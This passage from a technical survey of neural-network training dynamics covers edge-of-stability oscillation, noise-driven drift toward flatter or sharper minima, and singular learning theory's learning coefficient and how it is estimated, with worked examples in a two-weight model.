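The identity holds for any twice-differentiable loss, even when the weights are far from a minimum. But it constrains the curvature only if the steps stay large enough for long enough. On the quadratic loss ½λs² with λ below 2/η, the weights converge, the squared steps have a finite sum, and the weighted average of rₖ is λ. The identity still holds in this case, but it does not force the curvature toward 2/η.

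For a network, the identity implies that if an oscillation lasts a long time and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along its steps must be near 2/η. It does not explain why the oscillation starts or lasts, so progressive sharpening still needs a separate explanation. Litman acknowledges that the result does not predict how long training stays near this threshold or how the loss falls there.

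The same paper introduces the "edge coupling", a function of two successive sets of weights, a and b:

L(a) + L(b) − |a − b|²/(2η)

Its critical points are exactly the fixed points and two-point cycles of gradient descent. Near a fixed point, small cycles can therefore be found using the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. For two-layer linear networks of any width, Litman finds that cycles appear continuously as η passes its critical value. At (1, 1) in the two-weight model, the calculation gives a coefficient of 4η, which agrees with 16η/(x² + y²)². *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) unifies this approach with the continuous-time models.

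### What still needs explaining

Progressive sharpening still has no general explanation. Damian and colleagues assume it, and the papers on the central flow, Rod Flow and the bifurcation account all describe it as unexplained. Researchers have proved it only in special models. Liao and colleagues list two-layer linear networks and second-order regression, in which the model's output is a quadratic function of its weights.

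*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a small classifier trained with logistic loss, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η, given suitable starting weights and a learning rate of at least 0.9. During this period, the same neurons stay active, but the scores of some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss is most curved. In networks that fit their data with growing confidence, the scores move away from the boundary, so this mechanism can't be general.

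Experiments give some clues about what causes sharpening. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that greater network depth, more training data, and larger batches strengthen it. With SGD, sharpening is weaker at higher learning rates, especially with small batches. The paper leaves out width because the evidence on its effect is inconsistent.

The two-weight model shows that lowering the loss does not always raise the sharpness. If x and y start at the same small positive value, gradient flow keeps them equal. The sharpness begins near 1, dips to 0.5, then rises to 2 as the weights reach (1, 1). The rise comes from the Gauss–Newton term, whose nonzero eigenvalue x² + y² grows with the weights. From (2, 0.6), on the other side of the hyperbola, gradient flow also lowers the loss to zero, but the sharpness falls from 4.48 to 4.15. A general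 theory would need to explain why training in real networks usually resembles the first case.

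## How training drifts along flat directions

Linear analysis predicts that weights on a manifold of minima stay where they are. Training at the edge of stability is one exception, because the weights oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them toward flatter minima while it lasts. Below the stability threshold, the oscillation dies out, but random gradient noise can keep the weights slightly off the manifold indefinitely and, over many steps, move them a long way along it.

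### A valley whose width changes

Take the loss ½a(v)w², with a(v) positive. Its minima fill the v-axis, and a(v) is the curvature across this valley at position v. The derivative with respect to v is

½a′(v)w²

The gradient along v, ½a′(v)w², is zero on the valley floor, where w = 0, but has the same sign on both sides of it. If noise makes w fluctuate around zero, each step moves v by −½ηa′(v)E[w²] on average, toward lower curvature. These small movements add up because the loss is constant along the floor, so no gradient there pushes v back.

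To find E[w²], suppose the gradient in the w direction carries noise of variance s². Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²s². The two effects balance when

E[w²] = ηs² / (a(2 − ηa))

For small η this is about ηs²/(2a), so v moves by about −η²s²a′/(4a) per step.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version for any noise covariance, assuming the Morse–Bott condition holds along the manifold. They separate the slow drift from the fast fluctuation by tracking the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. Gradient flow never changes this endpoint, so only the noise moves it. As η goes to zero, the endpoint's path over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² approaches the solution of a stochastic differential equation on the manifold.

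### Noise in the labels

The best-understood case is label noise, where each training step adds a new random number ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to the target of the sampled example. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) analysed this case for networks with one output and squared loss.

At a zero-loss minimum, the gradient on example i is then −εgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that example. Every gᵢ is normal to the manifold, so the noise never pushes the weights directly along it. The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples is the Hessian, so the noise in a normal direction with curvature λ has variance σ²λ. Steeper directions have more noise but also a stronger restoring force. These effects cancel, so for small η the displacement has variance ησ²/2 in every normal direction.

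Each normal direction contributes to the drift as in the valley example, and together they move the weights along the manifold by

−(η²σ²/4) ∇ₜ tr H

per step. Here tr H is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and ∇ₜ is the part of the gradient tangent to the manifold. Label noise therefore makes training descend the trace among solutions that all fit the data. At zero loss, the trace equals the average of |gᵢ|², so a lower trace means outputs that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

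Blanc and colleagues proved that weights with zero training error attract this process exactly when they locally minimize the trace on the manifold. Their analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η goes to zero. Li, Wang and Arora later analyzed the process over its natural time scale of 1/(η²σ²) steps. Reaching the manifold takes only on the order of 1/η steps.

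Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allow larger learning rates, up to any fixed fraction of the stability limit. They show that training with batches of B examples approximately follows gradient descent on L + (ησ²/B)R, where

R = −(1/(2η)) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. When ηλᵢ is small, each term is close to λᵢ/4, which gives the trace again. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, its term grows without limit, so a larger learning rate penalizes the steepest directions disproportionately. Their theorem guarantees that training comes close to a point where the gradient of the combined loss nearly vanishes. It does not guarantee that this point is the flattest minimum.

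### The two-weight model with noisy targets

In the two-weight model, let the target be 1 + ε instead of 1, and write e = xy − 1 and D = x² − y² as before. The earlier identity for D still holds with e − ε in place of e, so one step multiplies D by

1 − η²(e − ε)²

The new ε is independent of e, so the average of (e − ε)² is σ² plus the average of e². Near the hyperbola, D therefore shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, D shrinks by about 0.25% per step and halves in roughly 280 steps.

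The fluctuations of e speed this up a little by raising the fraction to η²σ²/(1 − ηλ/2), where λ is the sharpness of the nearest minimum. The formula for R gives the same correction. With it, the first halving from (2, ½) takes about 230 steps. λ, which equals the trace here, starts at 4.25 and after 1,000 steps is typically within 0.03 of its lowest possible value, 2.

Without noise, gradient descent from (2, 0.6) at η = 0.1 lowers D by only about 0.06% before the error decays to zero and the parameters stop changing.

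Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) derive this exponential decay in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* for any two weights that affect each example's loss only through their product. The decay rate is proportional to the variance of the loss's derivative with respect to that product, and here that variance is σ². The gradient noise is εy for x and εx for y, so the two weights receive equally strong noise only when |x| = |y|.

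### Which kinds of noise produce a drift

Minibatch noise vanishes at zero loss, so SGD that reaches such a minimum stays there, just as gradient descent does.

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compare how long several kinds of noise take to move the weights along the manifold. Label noise takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, can take only 1/(ησ²) steps because it changes the average gradient directly. Minibatch noise produces no motion on either time scale.

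A similar fast drift occurs in the two-weight model if we compute each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. With independent perturbations of variance s² in x and y, the average loss gains a term ½s²(x² + y²), and D shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηs² per step. At η = 0.1, that is 20 times the rate for label noise of the same variance.

If we instead add the random numbers to the weights after each step, D changes by zero on average but wanders farther and farther from its starting value. Since the sharpness at a minimum is √(D² + 4), wandering in either direction eventually leads to sharper minima. In simulations by Ziyin, Li and Ueda, D likewise decayed under SGD but diverged when they injected independent noise.

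| Source of noise | Effect on D near the hyperbola |
|---|---|
| None, with the learning rate below the threshold | D stops changing when the error dies out |
| Random batches of examples that the model fits exactly | D stops changing when the error dies out |
| Targets, with variance σ² | D shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step |
| Weights at which the gradient is computed, with variance s² | D shrinks by a fraction 2ηs² per step |
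| Independent noise added to both weights after each step | D wanders with no average change |

Damian, Ma and Lee tested whether label noise can move a network away from a poor minimum. They started a residual network from two sets of weights that both classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One set classified only 76% of the test images correctly, and the other only 48%. They produced the worse set by first training the network on random labels. They then continued training from each set while flipping each label with probability 0.2. From the better set, the network matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and from the worse one it came within 1%. The trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose. But flipping labels also changes the loss that training minimizes, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower trace alone caused the improvement.

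Label noise can come from the data itself. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. In the two-weight model, if SGD uses one example at a time, two examples with the same input and targets 0.5 and 1.5 produce the drift calculated above. The noise never vanishes because no weights can fit both targets.

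Language-model training is closer to this case than to exact fitting. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) call zero-loss minima irrelevant for large language models. Without an exact fit, minibatch noise can keep the parameters drifting throughout training.

Noise may affect training before a network fits its data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed that SGD repeatedly left sharp valleys for flatter regions before settling in a final basin. Stronger noise delayed the settling and made a flatter final minimum more likely. This movement happens before the loss reaches zero, so it is compatible with the absence of drift at zero loss.

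### Does SGD seek flatness?

The label-noise theorems, often taken as evidence that SGD tends toward flat minima, cover networks with a single output, for which the noise covariance at a zero-loss minimum is automatically proportional to the Hessian. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD can drift toward sharper minima when a network has several outputs with different amounts of noise.

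They study deep linear networks trained with squared loss on targets Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and the noise ε can have a different variance in each output. Instead of following the steps of SGD, they use an approximation from earlier work, according to which SGD with a small learning rate minimizes

L + (η/4) E[|∇L_B|²]

where L_B is the loss on a random batch. Among weights with the same minimal L, this objective selects those with the smallest gradient fluctuations.

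At a minimum of the loss, the trace adds up the squared gradients of all outputs with equal weight. The fluctuation weights each output's squared gradient by the variance of that output's noise. Lowering the fluctuation can therefore raise the trace if it makes noisier outputs less sensitive to the parameters and less noisy outputs more sensitive.

Suppose a two-layer network is trained to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first output and 0.01 in the second. The flattest solution sets all four weights along the two paths to 1 and has a Hessian trace of 8. In the solution with the smallest fluctuation, the first- and second-layer weights are about 1.19 and 0.84 on the noisy path, and 0.12 and 8.4 on the quiet path. The small first-layer weight on the quiet path keeps the hidden signal weak, which reduces the noise that the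 noisy output adds to the second layer's gradient. The large second-layer weight adds little noise to the first layer's gradient because the quiet output has almost none. This solution has a trace of about 146, or 18 times the minimum.

Xu and colleagues prove that this selected trace does not depend on the initial weights, so a run may have to sharpen or flatten to reach the selected solution, depending on where it starts. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, the selected trace for a network with K layers lies between constant multiples of K√κ and Kκ. It equals the lowest possible trace only when all outputs have equal, uncorrelated noise. They use "sharpness" to mean the trace, but the largest eigenvalue obeys similar bounds when the noise, the inputs and V have aligned principal directions.

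In their experiments, three-layer linear networks converged to the predicted minimum trace under equal noise and became sharper under unequal noise. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the sharpening, which is direct evidence that the noise caused it. Small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also ended with a higher trace when the noise was more unequal, for both regression and classification. The effect levelled off at extreme noise ratios, which they attribute to training runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

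The theory keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate, so it can't describe the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate might suppress the sharpening. The theory also describes where training ends up, but not how or how quickly it gets there.

They suggest that the same mechanism could explain sharpening in language models, since a common word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. This may not carry over to cross-entropy. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token, a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p has gradient noise of variance p(1 − p) in the output score, and the loss has the same curvature there. Predictable tokens therefore contribute little noise and little curvature. In this case the noise covariance equals the Hessian, however uneven the uncertainty,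 so minimizing the fluctuation also minimizes the trace.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that standard minibatch noise favours flatter minima in language models. The handwritten-digit classification experiments by Xu and colleagues do not contradict this, because their noise did not have the variance that randomly drawn classes would produce. Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vector that encodes the correct class and converted the result to probabilities.

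However, real networks may not satisfy the equality closely. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that it requires conditions that deep networks typically violate. They find that the noise covariance is instead proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples. No one has yet measured the direction of the drift in a large language model.

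The theorems on the two sides are compatible because SGD lowers the trace of the Hessian when its noise is proportional to the Hessian and can raise it otherwise. For some noise, the drift doesn't lower any fixed quantity, and Damian, Ma and Lee construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

The drift also depends on the optimizer. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that, under label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the sum of the entries. The two sums can be smallest at different minima.

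### When a lower trace gives a simpler function

In the two-weight model, label noise moves the weights along the hyperbola without changing the function they compute. In larger networks, different zero-loss weights can give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs, so the drift can change how the network behaves on new data.

Li, Wang and Arora give an example from sparse regression, where the target depends on only k of d inputs. Their model multiplies input j by a coefficient wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², with trainable uⱼ and vⱼ. For inputs of ±1, the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For given coefficients, the trace is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero for each j, where it equals 4Σ|wⱼ|. Minimizing a sum of absolute values is a standard way to find sparse solutions. With label noise, the model recovers the target from a number of examples proportional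 to k ln d, starting from almost any initial weights. Without label noise, gradient descent with very large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

On the same kind of model, Adam's quantity is proportional to Σ√|wⱼ|, which favours sparse coefficients even more strongly. Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam needed less data than SGD to recover the target. Adam had no advantage in deep matrix factorization, where simple solutions have low rank instead of few nonzero entries.

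In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the link to a nonlinear network whose output is Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x), where θⱼ holds neuron j's incoming weights and φ is the activation. They prove that label noise makes all m neurons respond identically to any given training example. On example i, with target yᵢ, each neuron's input becomes φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m).

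We can see why from the trace, which for training inputs of length 1 is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons and examples. Suppose two neurons with φ(z) = z³ must produce a total output of 2 on one example. If both receive an input of 1, the sum is 18. If one neuron produces the entire output, its input is about 1.26 and the sum is about 22.7, so the trace is lower when the neurons contribute equally.

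When there are several examples, a minimum of the trace on the manifold must satisfy φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) = αᵢ, where αᵢ is the same number for every neuron. If φ″ is strictly increasing, θⱼ·xᵢ must also be the same for every neuron. If the neurons also start in the space spanned by the training inputs, they end with identical weights. The network then computes an increasing function of a single weighted sum of its inputs.

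The convergence theorem requires:

- linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions
- outgoing weights fixed at 1
- an activation such as z³ + νz with ν > 0, whose first and third derivatives are positive and which satisfies a further bound on its second derivative, or the pure cube z³
- a sufficiently small learning rate

Under these assumptions, training with label noise reaches the lowest trace from any initial weights in about 1/(η²σ²) steps, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. This is stronger than the guarantee for general networks, which is only that training reaches a point where the gradient of the regularized loss is nearly zero.

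These conditions exclude standard networks, because ReLU has no positive third derivative and most datasets have more examples than input dimensions. Gatmiry and colleagues tested the case of more examples than input dimensions, using 30 neurons, 15 examples and 10 dimensions. Most of the neurons they plotted moved together into clusters, although they did not all become identical, and no theorem yet covers this behaviour.

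### Why the Hessian at one point cannot give the drift

In the valley example, let a(v) be 1 + v, 1 − v or 1 near v = 0. All three losses have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and 0. But with the same noise in w, v drifts down for the first loss, up for the second, and not at all for the third. The drifts differ because the losses have different values of a′(v), a third derivative of the loss.

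The noise is equally important. In the two-weight model, the Hessian at (2, ½) is the same for every row of the table above, but D can shrink quickly, shrink slowly, wander or stay fixed, depending on the noise.

The gradient of the Hessian's trace and the covariance of the batch gradients can both be measured in principle. The average of vᵀHv over random vectors v with entries of ±1 is the trace of the Hessian H, so differentiating this average with respect to the weights estimates the trace's gradient without storing any third derivatives. For label noise with one output, this gradient gives the direction of the drift. Other kinds of noise also require the covariance, which determines how much the change in curvature along each direction contributes to the drift.

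## Measuring degeneracy that the Hessian cannot see

A zero Hessian eigenvalue does not determine how fast the loss rises along its eigenvector. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate minima, measures degeneracy using volume instead of derivatives. Its central quantity describes how quickly the volume of the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero.

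### Volume near a minimum

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimal loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a positive constant, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Since λ now denotes the learning coefficient, h denotes a curvature from here on.

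A smaller λ means a more degenerate minimum, because the volume shrinks more slowly as the loss tolerance decreases. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so describing the weights precisely enough to stay within the tolerance takes λ more bits.

If all D eigenvalues of the Hessian H are positive, the low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid with volume

V(ε) ≈ C(2ε)^(D/2) / √(det H)

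where C is the volume of the unit ball in D dimensions. In this case λ is D/2. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the formula infinite, whatever the loss does in that direction. Dropping the zero eigenvalues from the product avoids the infinity but treats every such direction as exactly flat.

The table compares four losses on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1.

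| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Area for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area for ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 | ¾ |
| x² | 2 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 | ½ |
| x²y² | 0 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.032 | ½, with m = 2 |

For x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε. For x² + y⁴, it extends √ε = 0.01 in the x direction but ε^(1/4) = 0.1 in the y direction, so its area is proportional to ε^(3/4). For x², it is a strip of width 2√ε that runs the whole length of the square.

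For x²y², the region surrounds both axes and has area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε). Because of the logarithm, lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ reduces this area only sevenfold, compared with tenfold for x². Fitting a pure power law to the two areas would give an exponent of about 0.43 instead of ½.

### Calculating the exponent

For a loss with two weights, one can often read λ from the exponents of its terms. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the method. One plots each term xᵃyᵇ as the point (a, b), attaches to each point the quadrant above and to the right of it, and takes the convex hull. If the coordinates are suitable and the diagonal enters this shape at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary joins (2, 0) to (0, 4) and meets the diagonal at δ = 4/3, so λ = ¾.

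The two-weight model shows why the coordinates matter. Near (1, 1), taking s = xy − 1 as one of the coordinates turns the loss into ½s², so λ is ½. The coordinates u = x − 1 and v = y − 1 suggest λ = 1 instead. In them the loss is ½(u + v + uv)², and its lowest-order terms, u², uv and v², put δ at 1. These terms form the square ½(u + v)², which vanishes along a whole line, so the method's condition on coordinates fails.

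The same substitution works at every minimum of the two-weight model, so the learning coefficient is ½ along the entire hyperbola. The sharpness, by contrast, is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without bound farther out. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse can change c but not λ, because it multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. In the two-weight model, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but both strips narrow at the same rate as ε falls.

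With more weights, the exact calculation requires a change of variables that turns the loss into a product of powers. Such a change always exists for an analytic loss, but finding it is usually impractical. Exact values of λ are known for deep linear networks and a few other models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

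### The rank of the Hessian and 2λ

In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss,

rank H ≤ 2λ

The proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of squares, one for each nonzero eigenvalue, plus a function of the remaining coordinates that has no second-order terms. Each square contributes ½ to λ, and the remaining function cannot make λ smaller.

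The function x² + y⁴ has an isolated minimum, while x², as a function of x and y, has a line of minima. The Hessian has rank 1 at the minimum in both cases, but 2λ is 1.5 for the first function and 1 for the second, because the quartic term adds ¼ to λ and nothing to the rank.

The exponential-neuron example from Luo and colleagues shows the same difference in a small network. With five training examples, the Hessian has rank 3 on most of the branch where the target neuron is split in two, and rank 4 on most of the branches where one neuron is silent. At these points λ is 2 in both cases, although the split-neuron solutions are more degenerate by rank. They have three quadratic directions, and two of their zero eigenvalues belong to quartic directions, so λ = 3/2 + 2/4. The silent-neuron solutions have four quadratic directions, so λ = 4/2.

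Under the Morse–Bott condition, every zero eigenvalue belongs to a flat direction and the bound becomes an equality. In an overparameterized network, λ for the training loss is half the number of equations at any solution where the matrix J of output derivatives has full rank. In the image network with 656,000 weights and 50,000 equations, λ would be 25,000 at every such solution, even if the solutions differ greatly in sharpness or in their outputs on new images. Only the constant c would distinguish their low-loss volumes. Watanabe's theory uses the expected loss over the data distribution, for which λ can still vary between solutions.

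Not every special solution has a smaller λ. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks with polynomial activations at certain singular points of the set of functions they can represent. At these points, λ equals half the difference between the number of weights and the number of symmetry dimensions, although one would expect it to be smaller.

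### Estimating λ by sampling

To estimate λ in a real network, Lau and colleagues measure how much the loss rises when the weights fluctuate around their trained values. Suppose we sample weights near a minimum with probability density proportional to e^(−bL), where b is a large number. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss ε of a sample has density proportional to

ε^(λ−1) e^(−bε)

The mean of this distribution is λ/b, so multiplying the average excess loss by b gives λ. For x² + y⁴, the x direction contributes ½ to λ and the y direction contributes ¼.

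Lau and colleagues set b = N/ln N, where N is the number of training examples. They add a penalty ½γ|w − w*|² to the exponent to keep the samples close to the trained weights w*. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which follows gradients from random batches and adds Gaussian noise to each step.

The penalty affects which directions count. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

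½ · bh / (bh + γ)

A direction contributes nearly ½ if its curvature is well above γ/b and almost nothing if its curvature is well below γ/b. With N = 50,000 and γ = 100, this cutoff is about 0.02. The total is half of what Muta and Imaizumi describe as MacKay's effective dimension, a soft count of the eigenvalues above a chosen level.

At a finite b, the estimate can therefore depend on sharpness even when λ does not. If b = γ in the two-weight model, the quadratic formula gives 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). Both values approach the true value of ½ as b grows. Lau and colleagues report an experiment in which the estimate was invariant to rescaling, so this error is not always noticeable.

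A spectrum without a gap is harder to handle. Meterez and colleagues found a language model whose small eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their rank. Halving the cutoff in such a tail approximately doubles the number of directions counted, and the estimate keeps growing until the cutoff is below the whole tail.

Deep linear networks provide the best test of the estimator because their exact learning coefficients are known. In networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values, including at minima found by SGD. There is no such check for nonlinear networks of practical size. Lau and colleagues also do not prove which conditions on γ allow their estimator to recover λ, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge.

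On ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Training loss could not explain the differences because it reached zero in most runs. However, the estimate responds to both curvature and degeneracy, and these settings can also change the curvature.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

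In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate throughout training. Their language model had two layers of attention and about 3 million weights, and was trained on part of the Pile. They placed stage boundaries at plateaus of the λ curve, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

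| Stage ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens tend to follow each other |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, and the use of token positions |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention heads that attend to the previous token |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
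| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear function from examples in its input. The estimated λ rose by 21.4 while the model learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, then by 149 while it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, the estimate fell by 12.3 and 44.1 as the model specialized to the kind of problem it had trained on. The loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05 in those stages, so they would have been hard to see from the loss curve alone. Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries between the stages either.

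Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive", which seems right for two small models. The timing alone does not establish that degeneracy causes a model to develop new abilities. The procedure also applies the estimator at every checkpoint, although λ is defined only at minima.

The estimates are hard to interpret as exponents. The five changes in the language model add up to about 58. If λ were that small at a minimum, the rank bound would allow at most 116 nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, but Meterez and colleagues resolved thousands in their larger language model. It is safer to treat the estimates as relative measurements at one sampling scale.

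### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume at a fixed tolerance instead of its exponent. The tolerance limits how much the network's behaviour can change. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and those of the trained network, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats.

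They search along a random direction from the trained weights for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. For a network with D weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^D over all directions. They count each point in proportion to its probability under the initialization distribution, so the result is the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

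An average of r^D is extremely hard to estimate by sampling because a few directions with large r dominate it. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using the squared gradients that Adam stores to sample flatter directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The resulting volume estimates are larger and probably more accurate, since the method very rarely overestimates by much, but the true volumes are unknown.

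To test whether volume is related to generalization, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. For one version, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted its training images but generalized worse than the normal one. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, then dropped below it around step 30,000. At about the same time, the losses on the validation images and the separate set diverged strongly. The experiment supports a link between small volume and poor generalization, but it does not test whether ordinary training tends to reach large volumes, because the extra term changed the objective.

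The estimated volume was roughly proportional to ε^(D/2), where ε is the tolerance, as it would be for a loss with no degeneracy. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the distribution of initial weights cuts off the flat directions. The sampling alone could also produce this result. If a loss is quadratic in some directions and constant in the rest, a random direction almost surely has a component in a quadratic one. The distance r at which the loss reaches ε is then proportional to √ε, so r^D is proportional to ε^(D/2) no matter how many flat directions there are.

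Measuring along straight lines also misses curved valleys such as the hyperbola in the two-weight model. The part of the low-loss region that straight lines from (1, 1) can reach has a length proportional to ε^(1/4) and a width proportional to ε^(1/2). Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(3/4), which gives an exponent of ¾ instead of the correct λ = ½.

### From volume to the outcome of training

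Watanabe's theorem on the role of λ concerns Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor averages over all possible weights, in proportion to their prior probability times the probability they assign to the data. The total share of a region around a minimum w* is proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ N·L(w*) + λ ln N

and L is the average negative log-probability of the training examples. Between two regions with equal loss, the one with the smaller λ has the larger share once N is large enough. *Patterning*, a paper on controlling what a network learns through its data, calls this internal model selection (*Patterning*, 2026). With 50,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ changes the ratio of the shares by a factor of 2.5 billion.

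A region with lower loss can also be less degenerate. Suppose its loss is 0.001 lower than another region's, but its λ is 5 higher. Ignoring constants, the more degenerate region has the larger share up to about 54,500 examples, and the lower-loss region does beyond that. The switch comes from adding data, not from training longer on the same data.

Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point, and volume need not determine where that path ends. With the loss x²y², for example, points where both weights are smaller than 0.1 in magnitude make up 18% of the low-loss region's area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 55% at ε = 10⁻⁸. This fraction approaches 100% as ε goes to zero, so with enough data a Bayesian predictor would concentrate near the origin. But gradient flow preserves x² − y², so a run from a random point in the square ends within 0.1 of the origin only about 3.5% of the time, however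 long it lasts. Label noise can make such endings more common by shrinking x² − y².

Conversely, the minima of the two-weight model all have the same λ and m but differ in sharpness, and gradient descent at η = 0.5 can settle only at those with sharpness at most 4.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the "volume hypothesis", the idea that volume largely determines which low-loss solution training finds. In the strongest version, training samples weights exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks. Even on a quadratic loss, gradient descent concentrates the weights faster in steep directions than in gentle ones, and gradient noise is usually stronger in steep directions too. In a weaker version, which they consider more plausible, the chance of ending anywhere in a basin is proportional to the prior probability of its low-loss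 region. As evidence that volume matters, they cite experiments on very simple tasks, where weights guessed at random until the training loss was low generalized about as well as weights found by gradient descent.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) attempts to derive the connection for SGD. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the learning coefficient determines how much space is available and a second exponent describes how much of it SGD can reach. The resulting steady state is a modified Bayesian distribution that gives less weight to regions SGD can't easily reach. The derivation assumes large batches and a diffusion rate that is the same in all directions and nearly constant within each region. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, but batch noise in real networks varies strongly with direction and vanishes at an exact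 fit.

Muta and Imaizumi connect λ to generalization without assuming Bayesian prediction. Near a global minimum of the expected loss, they bound the number of small balls needed to cover the loss functions of nearby networks. For balls of radius τ, the number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

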